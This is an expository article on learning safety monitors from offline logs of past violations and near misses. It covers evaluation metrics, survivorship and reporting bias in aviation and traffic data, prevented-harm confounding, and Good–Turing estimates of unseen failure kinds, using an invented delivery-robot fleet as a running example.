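# Learning safety monitors from offline logs of past violations

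## What a monitor learned from logs does, and what counts as a new failure

A safety monitor is a component that watches a running system, such as a delivery robot, a landing aircraft or a language model, and raises an alarm or intervenes when harm seems near. Engineers traditionally write its rules by hand as conditions that must always hold, such as a minimum distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor checks them continuously. To build a monitor from logs, they instead fit a statistical model to stored records of past failures and near misses, then use the model to score each new situation for danger. The main open question about this method is whether the model can recognise a danger that no record contains, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a new danger.

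### Why people learn from stored records

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that hand-written rules work well where sensors can measure the state of the system and experts can define the hazards formally. Such rules are harder to write for a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image, because engineers have no simple second instrument to check it against, and a rule about the activation of one neuron would mean nothing to a safety analyst. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues argue in *Learning What to Monitor* that modern systems are too complex for engineers to specify every property worth monitoring in advance. Their program extends the list of monitored properties by searching the traces of past failures for new logical rules.

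Some failures are easy to recognise in a photograph but very hard to define mathematically. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm lift an open bag of sweets. They labelled camera observations as safe or unsafe and trained a classifier on the labels, because nobody has a convenient formula for "spilled" in terms of positions and joint angles. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), which covers functions that mark which actions keep a system inside a safe set, also gives spilling as its example of a constraint that is hard to specify analytically.

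People use old examples to learn the rules because collecting new ones is too dangerous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call learning "offline" when the learner gets a fixed dataset and can't interact further with the environment. They point to driving and healthcare as fields where collecting data by trial and error is dangerous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about robots, which cannot safely crash thousands of times to produce training data. Both works concern systems that learn how to act, but the reasoning also applies to a monitor that learns from an offline log, a fixed set of records it can't add to by trying things out.

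A company with robots on real pavements has to wait for failures to happen, but researchers can collect them in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) ran trained agents on three standard benchmark problems, labelled each run safe or unsafe, and fitted a model that could predict violations roughly halfway through a run.

### Violations and near misses

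A violation is an event in which the system breaks a stated safety condition. Zolfagharian and colleagues call a state unsafe if at least one safety requirement fails in it, and a run unsafe if it contains such a state. The condition applies to the whole system, so a component can make an error without causing a violation. For example, an image classifier can misread a sign that has no bearing on the next manoeuvre. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) criticises existing methods for predicting component errors like this instead of violations by the whole system.

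A violation does not have to hurt anyone. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definitions used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, in which an AI incident is an event where an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, a delivery robot that crosses an empty street on a red light commits a violation without causing an incident.

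A near miss is an event that came close to a violation by some stated measure. Traffic researchers have long worked with near misses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which road users interact constantly, interactions that approach a collision are conflicts, and near misses are the conflicts severe enough to deserve review, usually because a measure has passed a threshold. The best-known measure is time-to-collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing.

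Researchers set the threshold differently. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of simulated driving scenarios, sets it at 1.0 second for a near miss and 0.5 seconds for an unsafe event. Zhang, Yang and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data*, count anything under 1.5 seconds, or any braking harder than 3.5 metres per second squared, as a near miss. An encounter at 1.2 seconds is therefore a near miss by their definition but safe in *AgentDrive*. Zhang and colleagues also list earlier studies with braking thresholds from 0.4 to 3 metres per second squared, so the same driving data yield different counts depending on the study.

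Even studies with similar definitions report very different ratios of near crashes to crashes. *Crashing Left vs. Right* draws on SHRP 2, a large American study of everyday driving, and reports 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near crashes, or about 1.6 near crashes per crash. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* uses 68 crashes and 760 near crashes from an earlier study of 100 cars, or about 11 near crashes per crash. Both define a near crash by a rapid evasive manoeuvre. SHRP 2 also counts a single tyre leaving the road as a crash, which may explain part of the gap.

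Some measures are also available too late to trigger an alarm. Post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another entering it, cannot be calculated until the event is over. Salah and colleagues point out that it cannot warn of that event, though engineers can use it to label old records.

### The training problem

In an invented example, a fleet of delivery robots has made 1,000,000 trips. Its log records 200 violations, each on a separate trip, and 1,800 near misses. Engineers have sorted the violations by cause into 60 kinds, such as tipping over on a wet kerb or rolling into a glass door. Thirty of the kinds appear only once, and the other 30 account for the remaining 170 violations.

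Each record x might be the sensor readings from part of a trip or the transcript of a conversation with a language model. Its label y is 1 if the record belongs to a violation and 0 otherwise. Training produces a function s that assigns each record a danger score s(x), and the monitor raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold t.

An alarm is useful only if x ends before the violation does its damage, so y has to describe a future event. Nakamura and colleagues separate the failure set, in which the sweets are already on the table, from a larger unsafe set, in which they will end up there whatever the robot does next. A person can tell from a photograph whether a state is in the failure set. But the log does not mark when the spill became inevitable, so the monitor's builders have to work that out from a model of how the system moves or approximate it, for example by labelling the last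 few seconds before each failure as dangerous.

What a builder can do next depends on which records survive.

If the log contains only violations, every y equals 1, and a monitor that flags everything is consistent with the data. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes this extreme, where a system that lets no input pass without a warning is safe but performs badly. Builders often have unexamined recordings as well. This is close to the problem in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020), where all the labelled examples come from one class and the rest have no label. The unexamined recordings may include violations that nobody noticed, so treating them all as safe could train the monitor on some wrong labels.

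**Violations plus ordinary operation.** The fleet is in this position if the company keeps its uneventful trips. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains how this task differs from standard classification, which assumes that the examples represent both classes. Anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, and a handful of labelled anomalies will rarely represent all of that. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) also treats the available abnormal samples as a partial view of the abnormal class. With both kinds of record, builders can still measure both missed violations and false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a robot monitor without formal guarantees on detecting failures, and notes that such guarantees would require both successful and unsuccessful runs for calibration.

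A monitor can be trained on ordinary operation only, so that it flags departures from normal behavior. This requires no examples of violations, so in principle the monitor can catch an unprecedented failure as easily as a familiar one. But Lin (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, objects that an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data, does not necessarily lead to a safety violation. Dario and colleagues note that a model can also go wrong on inputs that closely resemble its training data.

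### New instances, new kinds and shifts

"The monitor caught a failure it had never seen" can describe three quite different achievements.

The easiest new failure for a monitor to detect is another instance of a known kind. For example, a robot tips over on a wet kerb, and the log already contains several similar falls. The details differ, but the pattern in the sensor readings probably resembles one in the training data.

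A new kind of failure has no example in the log. Suppose a robot's wheel drops into a tram rail for the first time in the fleet. The monitor can flag the event only if it shares features with recorded failures, such as a sudden tilt, or if it looks unlike normal driving. Whether it counts as a new kind depends partly on how engineers defined the categories. If they had grouped falls and trapped wheels under "loss of mobility", the tram rail incident would be a new instance of a known kind. Anyone making a claim about new kinds of failure therefore needs to specify how broad the kinds are.

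A shift happens when the records themselves change. When the company fits new cameras or updates the driving software, even a fall from a kerb produces different readings. Dario and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, a change in the form of the input such as lighting or sensor characteristics, from semantic shift, a change in the content of the scene such as a new class of object. Zolfagharian and colleagues warn that an environment's dynamics can change after deployment. The monitor can also cause a shift. Once it starts stopping robots, some trips that would have ended in a violation end in a halt, and the log no longer shows what would have happened.

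### Measuring a monitor

Recall is the share of true violations that the monitor flags, P(s(x) > t | y = 1). The violations it fails to flag are misses. The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it wrongly flags, P(s(x) > t | y = 0). Precision is the share of alarms that are real violations, P(y = 1 | s(x) > t). Lowering t never lowers recall or the false positive rate, but it usually lowers precision.

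Suppose the fleet makes another million trips with another 200 violations, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor catches 180 violations but also raises 9,998 false alarms on the 999,800 other trips. Its precision is therefore 1.8%, and staff would check more than fifty alarms for each violation they found. Near misses count as safe cases under the definitions above, since the robot broke no condition, so flagging them lowers precision. Many operators would be very pleased with a monitor that flagged the same 180 violations, all 1,800 near misses and nothing else, even though its precision would be only 9%.

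Researchers compare monitors without fixing the threshold t by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every value of t. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen safe case, with ties counting half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare violations are, so the monitor with 1.8% precision could easily have an AUC of 0.99.

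Real evaluations often include very few failures. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that a monitor on a physical robot caught 8 of 11 failures at a stove task and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. That is a recall of 73%, but a standard 95% confidence interval is roughly 40% to 90%.

### Random splits and withheld kinds

The usual way to estimate these numbers is to set aside a random part of the log for testing and train on the rest. If the fleet's engineers set aside a fifth, the test set will contain about 40 violations. On average, six of these will be of kinds that appear only once in the log, and so never in the training data. Most of the other 34 will have at least one violation of the same kind in the training data. A monitor that caught those 34 and missed all six would have a recall of 85%, and readers could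 not tell from that figure that the six it missed were all of kinds absent from the training data.

Near-duplicates make this problem worse, because a random split can leak information between the training and validation sets. To avoid this, Dario and colleagues split their landing images by runway, with 22 runways for training and 5 for validation, since pictures of the same runway are very similar.

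Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. The AUC was 0.997 when the test and training prompts came from the same public datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin withheld each dataset from training in turn and tested on it. This means the chance that a harmless prompt outscores a malicious one rose from 0.3% to 8.8%. Many of the datasets were wholly malicious or wholly benign, so a classifier could do well by recognising a prompt's source rather than its intent.

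Withholding a dataset from training doesn't guarantee that its attack types will be new to the monitor, since two datasets may contain the same type of attack. Fomin also describes the opposite gap, in which an earlier detector was tested on attack types absent from its training, but the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. A strict test has to withhold from training both the attack type and any traces of the dataset it came from.

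Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, withheld whole kinds of failure from the training data of a guard model, a classifier that labels a language model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. They set the threshold t so that the model flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. It then caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the sort it had trained on, and an average of 38.8% across seven withheld kinds.

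*Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (2022) uses a similar pair of tests for images. In its general setting, the few training anomalies come from all the anomaly classes in the test set. In its hard setting, they come from one class, and the test anomalies come only from the others. The invented fleet could run the hard test too, but 30 of its kinds of violation were seen only once, and a monitor trained on one of those kinds would have a single violation to learn from.

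## Which failures reach the log and which are missing

A log of violations is rarely a random sample of the violations that happened. Abraham Wald, a statistician in a research group at Columbia University during the Second World War, worked on an extreme case of this problem. He wanted to estimate how vulnerable planes were to enemy fire, but bullet holes could be counted only on the planes that came back.

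*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, the Center for Naval Analyses' 1980 reprint of Wald's memoranda, includes an example with invented data. Of 400 planes on a bombing mission, 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. The engines make up 26.9% of the planes' area but have only 19.3% of the 202 hits on the returning planes. The fuselage makes up 34.6% of the area and has 38.6% of the hits.

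The calculation starts with q, the chance that a plane survives a single hit, on the assumption that earlier hits do not weaken it. A plane that takes j hits returns with probability q^j. So if a share a_j of all 400 planes came back with j hits, the share that took j hits in the first place must have been a_j/q^j. Added together, these shares have to equal the share of planes that took any hits at all, which is 1 − a_0 if enemy fire caused every loss:

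a_1/q + a_2/q² + a_3/q³ + a_4/q⁴ = 1 − a_0

The solution is q = 0.85. To get the probability that a plane survives a hit to one part, Wald multiplies q by that part's share of the hits on returning planes and divides by its share of all hits, which the example assumes is equal to its share of the area. For the engines this gives 0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269 = 0.61. A hit on an engine therefore brings the plane down with probability 0.39, compared with 0.05 for a hit on the fuselage, even though the returning planes have twice as many holes in the fuselage as in the engines.

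Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, finds very little evidence for the popular story that Wald talked the generals out of armouring the wrong part of the plane. In his memoranda, which are dry and technical, Wald only remarks that such results could guide the placing of armour. But a colleague, W. Allen Wallis, later recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits.

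Wald needed to know how many planes had set out and how hits were distributed over a plane before any losses, and he could not learn either from the returning planes. He proposed to work out the distribution of hits from the dispersion of the guns or by firing dummy bullets. Without that distribution, the problem has no solution. If every hit on the returning planes is in one area, the enemy may never hit the other area, or every plane hit there may be lost, and the data fit both explanations equally well.

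### Recording probabilities

For any log, let p be the chance that a certain kind of violation happens on a trip, and r the chance that the company records it if it happens. That kind then enters the log at a rate of p × r per trip. If r were the same for every kind, the log would contain fewer violations than occurred, but in the same proportions. In practice, r can vary greatly from one kind to another.

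Suppose the invented fleet's log contains 45 falls from kerbs and 5 scrapes against parked cars. A robot that falls over cannot get up, so staff have to fetch it, and the company records 90% of falls. A robot that scrapes a car drives on, and the company records only 5% of scrapes. The fleet therefore had about 50 falls and 100 scrapes, so scrapes were twice as common as falls even though the log contains nine times as many falls.

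### How failures go missing

A failure can destroy the data recorded about it. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) collects 50 drone-related reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which American pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily report incidents. One describes a government drone that lost its link during a mapping mission and never came back. The pilot could still report the loss, so the log has a label for the event, but any onboard readings that a monitor needs to learn from were lost with the drone.

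Rules about which agency handles which event can have a similar effect. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds ASRS, and according to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the database, ASRS does not process reports of aviation accidents but forwards them to the National Transportation Safety Board. Fewer than 20% of submitted reports end up in the database. Hooey (2021), the system's director, said that ASRS receives about 100,000 reports a year, which staff triage by their safety content. A few drone crashes appear in the database, but a monitor trained on it would learn mainly from near misses and broken rules.

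Other failures never enter a log because nobody notices them. In one of the 50 drone reports, a pilot learned only after the flight that a drone had come dangerously close. In another, a member of a search-and-rescue team later reread the team's flying permit and realised that it did not cover a demonstration they had given. Both cases reached NASA because someone eventually found out. If a language model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and the user believes it, perhaps nobody will ever notice the mistake.

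People also don't report some failures they know about. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 1,744 voluntary reports by pilots at a European airline about incidents caused by pilot error or rule-breaking. Slips in carrying out procedures or handling the aircraft accounted for 75% of them, deliberate violations for 16% and bad decisions for under 9%. From these counts alone, we can't tell whether pilots rarely make bad decisions or rarely report them. But the study cites an earlier survey in which pilots said they were unlikely to report decision errors, and an estimate that poor decisions, such as landing with less fuel than the law requires, cause the most unreported incidents.

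The study lists lack of trust, fear and shame among the reasons earlier research found for not reporting. In its own data, reluctance also seems to affect what people write. Confidential reports mentioned an average of 1.76 underlying conditions, such as fatigue or distraction, compared with 1.22 in other reports. The study also set aside 19 reports that pilots wrote at the airline's request after its flight data monitoring detected extreme deviations. Flight data monitoring records every flight, so it does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, but it can find only the deviations it measures.

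The designers of ASRS tried to address people's reluctance to report. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, pilots and others distrusted an earlier programme because the FAA, which enforces the rules, collected the reports itself, so the FAA asked NASA to take over as a neutral party. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* states that people are generally willing to share what they know if their identity is protected and they face no disciplinary or legal consequences.

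Incentives can also distort a log. The FAA offers limited immunity to people who report within ten days, and concedes that some may file a report to reduce their culpability after breaking a regulation. About 20 of the 50 drone reports come from drone pilots who had flown in a place or way they had no permission for. NASA selected these records for relevance, so they don't show how common such reports are overall. Still, immunity gives a pilot more reason to report an airspace violation than a strange motor noise.

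### What NASA says its data cannot show

NASA warns users of its ASRS data that the reports are voluntary, so they are not a random sample and can't be used to infer how common a problem is. ASRS receives several thousand reports a year of planes straying from their altitude, which could be more than half of all such events or a small fraction. Near midair collisions may seem more common in one area than another because pilots there know the system better. NASA says these biases are "not fully known or measurable". The only firm statistical conclusion it offers is a lower bound on the number of events. For example, if 881 people report a track deviation, at least 881 deviations happened. NASA considers the narratives the most valuable part of the data because they explain why things went wrong.

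ASRS reports seem poorly suited to training a monitor, because a classifier learns from relative frequencies and the FAA says that people should not generally use ASRS information to determine distributions or trends. The FAA does recommend the data for identifying hazards, so engineers could use the reports to list what a monitor should watch for and estimate the probabilities from other data.

The probabilities have been difficult to get from other sources. NASA also ran a survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, which asked pilots about safety incidents instead of waiting for them to submit reports. A committee of the National Academies found that a significant proportion of the non-zero answers were implausible. Some pilots reported 300 to 650 flights in 60 days, or roughly 5 to 11 every day. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reported the conclusion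 that nobody should use this survey to measure rates or trends either.

### Harm that somebody prevented

Suppose remote operators watch the delivery robots at road crossings and can stop them. Of 1,000 approaches to a crossing, 100 would end in a collision if nobody stepped in, and the operators prevent 95 of these. Of 1,000 trips on comparable stretches of open road, 10 end in a collision, and the operators prevent none. The log therefore shows a collision rate of 0.5% at crossings and 1.0% on open road. A monitor trained on these outcomes would rate open road as twice as dangerous as crossings, although crossings would be ten times as dangerous as open road if nobody stepped in.

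The monitor's figures are accurate as long as the operators stay. They become badly wrong if the company uses the monitor to replace the operators, or tells them to watch only the robots with high scores. Automatic safeguards create the same gap in the log. An emergency brake prevents collisions, and a filter that blocks a request to a language model prevents the model from answering it.

Near misses fill only part of this gap. When an operator stops a robot ten metres from the kerb, the time-to-collision stays well above any usual threshold, so the log contains neither a collision nor a near miss.

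In a well-known real case from medicine, a system trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death (Caruana, 2017). The pattern was real because doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the predictions were meant to identify low-risk patients who could be treated as outpatients. Asthmatics might then have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive.

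People noticed the problem because they could read the rule. Caruana suspects that a more accurate neural network trained for the same purpose had also learned the pattern, and asks what other bad patterns it might have learned that the rule-learning system missed. Deleting the effect of asthma from the network would not have removed those other patterns.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which someone's decision determines which outcomes the data show. For example, a court can see whether a defendant turns up for trial only if a judge has released them. Similarly, the robots' log contains the label that matters, whether a collision would have happened without help, only for the approaches where nobody intervened.

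Deleting the approaches in which operators intervened doesn't correct the collision rate. If they intervened only on the 95 that needed it, 905 approaches remain, with 5 collisions, and the rate is still only 0.55%. Operators intervene when they see danger, not at random, so the remaining approaches aren't a fair sample. Operators may also respond to something no sensor recorded, such as a driver looking down at a phone. Two approaches with identical records can then carry different risks, and the one without an intervention was probably safer.

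### Whether near misses share the causes of accidents

Near misses are appealing as training data because they are so numerous. The usual justification goes back to Heinrich, a pioneer of workplace safety research, whose ratio is commonly given as 1 major injury to 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. The chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* also gives a later ratio by Bird, who drew on 1.5 million reported incidents. Bird found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage for every serious or disabling injury.

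The chapter shows how unstable these ratios are. On American railways between 1997 and 2000, direct employees suffered 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries, or about 284 injuries per death. Contractors suffered 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries, or about 47 per death (the chapter prints 77, which does not match its own counts). Contractors may do more dangerous work, but they may also be more reluctant to report injuries, in which case the ratio partly reflects how often injuries are reported.

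Even a perfectly stable ratio wouldn't establish that near misses and accidents have the same causes. The invented fleet's ratio of nine near misses to every violation would be the same if all the near misses involved pedestrians and all the violations involved kerbs. Training a monitor on near misses depends on the stronger claim, known as the common-cause hypothesis, that near misses arise in the same way as accidents and differ from them mainly in luck.

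The chapter's evidence is mixed. It mentions preliminary data from the Dutch chemical industry that support the hypothesis, and a study that found a correlation between traffic conflicts and accidents. That correlation is weak support, because a busy junction will have more of both whatever their causes.

Wright analysed 165 confidential reports from Scottish railways, comparing near misses, such as a train that slid past its platform on a slippery rail, with unsafe acts, such as a driver carrying out a brake test in the wrong way. Technical faults made up about 21% of the causes of near misses but only 1.3% of the causes of unsafe acts, while organisational and managerial problems made up 30% and 54% respectively. Accidents went to a different body and are in neither group, so the comparison does not test whether near misses predict accidents. It does show that events without injuries can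 have very different causes, so pooling them all as "near misses" produces a mixture.

Studies that record ordinary driving have an advantage here because the cameras run whether or not anyone files a report. But the two American studies described earlier differ widely in their ratio of near crashes to crashes. If a builder used both kinds of event as positive examples, near crashes would make up 61% of the positives from SHRP 2 and 92% of those from the 100-car study. A monitor trained on the 100-car data would therefore be almost entirely a detector of near crashes.

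The definition of a near crash in these studies also creates a problem, because it requires an evasive manoeuvre and so covers only cases where somebody reacted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attentive and distracted drivers each meet 100 dangerous situations. The attentive drivers swerve in time in 95 and crash in 5, while the distracted drivers swerve in time in 50 and crash in 50. Distraction multiplies crashes by ten but cuts near crashes almost in half. A model trained on the near crashes alone would learn that distraction is protective, just as the pneumonia model learned that asthma was.

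Aviation defines near misses differently. Of the 50 drone reports, 14 describe near midair collisions, and in 13 of those the reporter says nobody took evasive action. None of the 13 would count as near misses under the driving studies' definition. Someone building a monitor can avoid much of this problem by measuring near misses by distance or time, and by checking separately for each cause whether near misses and violations occur in the same circumstances. With only a handful of violations per cause, that check will often be inconclusive.

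### Repairs and their assumptions

The simplest correction is to weight each recorded violation by 1/r. In the earlier example, the 45 falls count as 45/0.9 = 50 and the 5 scrapes count as 5/0.05 = 100, which restores the true proportions. But the builder has to know r, and a voluntary log does not contain it. The National Academies say that a survey sample provides a basis for statistical inference when its designers drew it by a specified probability mechanism. A voluntary log has no such mechanism, because employees decide for themselves whether to fill in a form.

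The company could estimate r by having staff watch the complete video of a random sample of trips and check which violations the log missed. This audit is the equivalent of Wald's dummy bullets. It is slow when violations are rare. If there were 100 scrapes in a million trips, staff would find an average of one scrape for every 10,000 trips they reviewed.

Large weights also make an estimate sensitive to chance. With a weight of 20, the 5 scrapes in the log give an estimate of 100, but the log could easily have contained 3 or 7, which would have given 60 or 140. Weighting assumes that recorded scrapes resemble unrecorded ones. If the company hears only about loud scrapes, weighting them by 20 gives the monitor the equivalent of 100 loud scrapes and no information about quiet ones.

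**Capture-recapture**, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many events are missing by comparing two lists. If staff reports contain n₁ scrapes, complaints from car owners contain n₂, and m scrapes appear on both lists, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. This assumes that staff reported the same share of all scrapes as of the scrapes owners complained about, which holds only if appearing on one list doesn't change a scrape's chance of appearing on the other.

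That is doubtful for scrapes, because a loud one is more likely to reach both lists. Suppose there were 400 scrapes, 100 loud and 300 quiet, and each list includes half of the loud ones and a tenth of the quiet ones. Each list then has 80 scrapes, with 28 on both. The formula gives 229, a little over half of the true number. An analyst also has to match the entries on the two lists, and measures that encourage reporting can make this harder. For example, NASA removes names, company affiliations and exact times from ASRS reports.

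Builders can also treat trips without a recorded violation as unlabelled and use the positive-unlabelled learning described earlier. If the company records violations with the same probability c in every situation x, then P(recorded violation | x) = c × P(violation | x). A model trained to separate recorded violations from everything else will then rank situations correctly by risk, and dividing its scores by c gives the actual risk.

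When the recording probability varies between situations, the model can rank their risks in the wrong order. Suppose a narrow gap between parked cars carries a 2% risk of a scrape and a wet kerb a 0.5% risk of a fall. If scrapes are recorded 5% of the time and falls 90% of the time, the model will learn scores of 0.1% for the gap and 0.45% for the kerb. The builder can try to model the recording probability as a function of x, but then needs evidence or assumptions from outside the log to decide whether a situation has few recorded violations because it is safe or because nobody reports them.

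The first step in accounting for prevented harm is to log every intervention. Counting each one as a violation that would have happened overestimates the risk, because careful operators also stop robots that would have been fine. If they intervened on 295 of the 1,000 approaches to crossings, and 200 of those interventions were unnecessary, this method gives a risk of 30% when the true risk is 10%. Counting only the 5 violations that occurred gives 0.5%. Without further assumptions, a builder can conclude from the log only that the risk is between 0.5% and 30%. That range is wide, but it is much more useful than the 0.5% estimate alone, because it shows that crossings may be far more dangerous than open road.

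Builders can narrow the range by replaying each intervention in a simulator without the operator, if the simulator correctly predicts how pedestrians and drivers would have reacted. They can also compare operators who intervene often with those who seldom do, since the latter let more outcomes happen, but this works only if both groups get similar trips. Telling operators not to intervene on randomly chosen occasions would be the cleanest method, but it means allowing some collisions. Caruana makes the same objection about pneumonia, where withholding treatment from asthmatics to collect the correct data would be unethical.

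### Kinds with no chance of entering the log

All of these corrections fail for a kind of violation with r = 0. The log then contains p × 0 = 0 examples of it, however often it happens, so there are no records to weight. In the scrape example, if neither list could include quiet scrapes, each would contain 50 loud ones, with 25 in common, and capture-recapture would give an estimate of 100 however many quiet scrapes there were. With a model for positive and unlabelled data, the quiet scrapes would all be among the unlabelled trips, with no labelled example to connect them to. Logging interventions adds no examples if no operator ever noticed the danger.

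The quiet scrapes are another example of Wald's unhit area, and collecting more data of the same sort won't reveal them. The log does give some evidence about kinds of violation that the company would record but that haven't happened yet, because the kinds already in it help estimate how many others to expect. To capture quiet scrapes, the company has to change what it records, for instance by fitting the robots with contact sensors. Every later scrape would then have a chance of entering the log, but scrapes missing from the million trips already logged would stay missing.

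## How much of what can go wrong the log covers

The number of kinds of violation that appear only once in a log gives a rough idea of how many kinds are missing from it. Good (1953) worked this out for animals in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*. If a naturalist catches N animals at random and n₁ species turn up exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about n₁/N. Good credited the formula to Alan Turing and listed accident proneness among its possible applications.

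The invented fleet's log records 200 violations, and 30 kinds of violation appear in it exactly once. The chance that the next violation will be of a kind not in the log is therefore about 30/200, or 15%. The log's coverage, the share of future violations whose kind it already contains, is about 85%.

### Where the formula comes from

If each of the 200 violations is removed from the log in turn and compared with the other 199, exactly 30 have no match, because their kind appears only once in the log. Each of those 30 would have surprised anyone who had only the other 199 records.

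A kind that accounts for a share p of all violations is missing from a log of N violations with probability (1 − p)^N. The expected share of future violations that belong to missing kinds is the sum of p(1 − p)^N over all kinds. A kind appears exactly once with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1), so the expected value of n₁/N is the sum of p(1 − p)^(N−1). The two sums differ only by one in the exponent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites a proof that the gap between them is at most 1/N, which is half a percentage point for the fleet.

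Good's method also lowers the estimates for kinds in the log. The naive estimate for a kind seen once is 1 violation in 200, but many equally rare kinds did not appear at all, so the ones that did appeared partly by chance. Good multiplies the naive estimate by 2n₂/n₁, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. If 10 of the fleet's kinds appear twice, the factor is 20/30, and each kind seen once probably causes about 1 violation in 300.

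### How far to trust the 15%

Chance alone makes the estimate fairly rough. Rajaraman and colleagues show that for large N its mean squared error is about

(1/N) × [2n₂/N + (n₁/N)(1 − n₁/N)].

With n₂ = 10, the typical error for the fleet is 3.4 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between about 8% and 22%. In the worst case, the typical error with 200 violations is about 5.6 points.

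The estimate is much less informative when the missing share is tiny. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* notes that no estimator is accurate relative to the true share for every distribution, however large the sample. A builder may learn that the missing kinds are rare without learning whether they make up 0.1% or 1% of violations. That difference matters a great deal if the missing kinds include the fatal ones.

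A bigger problem is that the estimate depends on how engineers divide violations into kinds. If the fleet's engineers merged their 60 kinds into 12 broad ones and only 2 of these appeared once, the estimate would drop to 1%. If they described every violation in enough detail to make it unique, the estimate would rise to 100%. Neither change would affect the robots or the monitor. The most useful kinds for this estimate are probably those where a monitor trained on some of the violations recognises the rest, but engineers can test this only for kinds with several violations.

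Good's formula also assumes a random sample. Suppose 40 of the log's 45 falls from kerbs happened on one icy morning. They are closer to one event than to 40, and counting them as one raises the estimate to 30/161, or 19%. A single trip can also involve several kinds of violation, as when a robot slips off a kerb and then hits a parked car. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) gives a formula of the same form for this case, but the result is the expected number of new kinds of violation in the next record, which can exceed one.

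Finally, the 15% applies to the next violation that the company records. Suppose that for every 200 recorded violations, another 100 happen that are of kinds the log can't record. Of the next 300 violations, about 30 will be of recordable kinds not yet in the log and 100 of unrecordable kinds, so the log lacks the kinds behind 43% of them. The unrecordable kinds add nothing to n₁ because they never appear in the log.

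### A particular kind that has never happened

Good–Turing estimates the combined probability of all unseen events. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that people often want a limit on the probability of one particular unseen event instead. For example, an engineer might ask how often a robot's wheel could drop into a tram rail, given that it has not happened in a million trips.

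If the event has probability p on each trip, the chance of n trips without it is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives the **rule of three**, in which 3/n is an upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the probability of an event that has not occurred in n trials. For the tram rail, the limit is 3 per million trips. If the company would record only 5% of such incidents, the limit rises to 60 per million.

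Adding these limits together can give too high a total. An engineer who imagined 100 hazards that had never happened, and allowed 3 violations per million trips for each, would expect 300 per million from those hazards. The fleet has only 200 per million from all causes, and the Good–Turing estimate for all new kinds combined is about 30.

The rule of three also shows why testing for very rare harms takes so long. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) considers a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles and recommends testing for 3 to 10 times that distance. The lower figure matches the rule, since 300 million miles without a mishap would be just enough to support the target.

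### Heavy tails

In the same talk, Koopman compares two imaginary self-driving cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first is prone to 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car is prone to 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, so the same testing reveals only 1% of them. Fixing all of those extends the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

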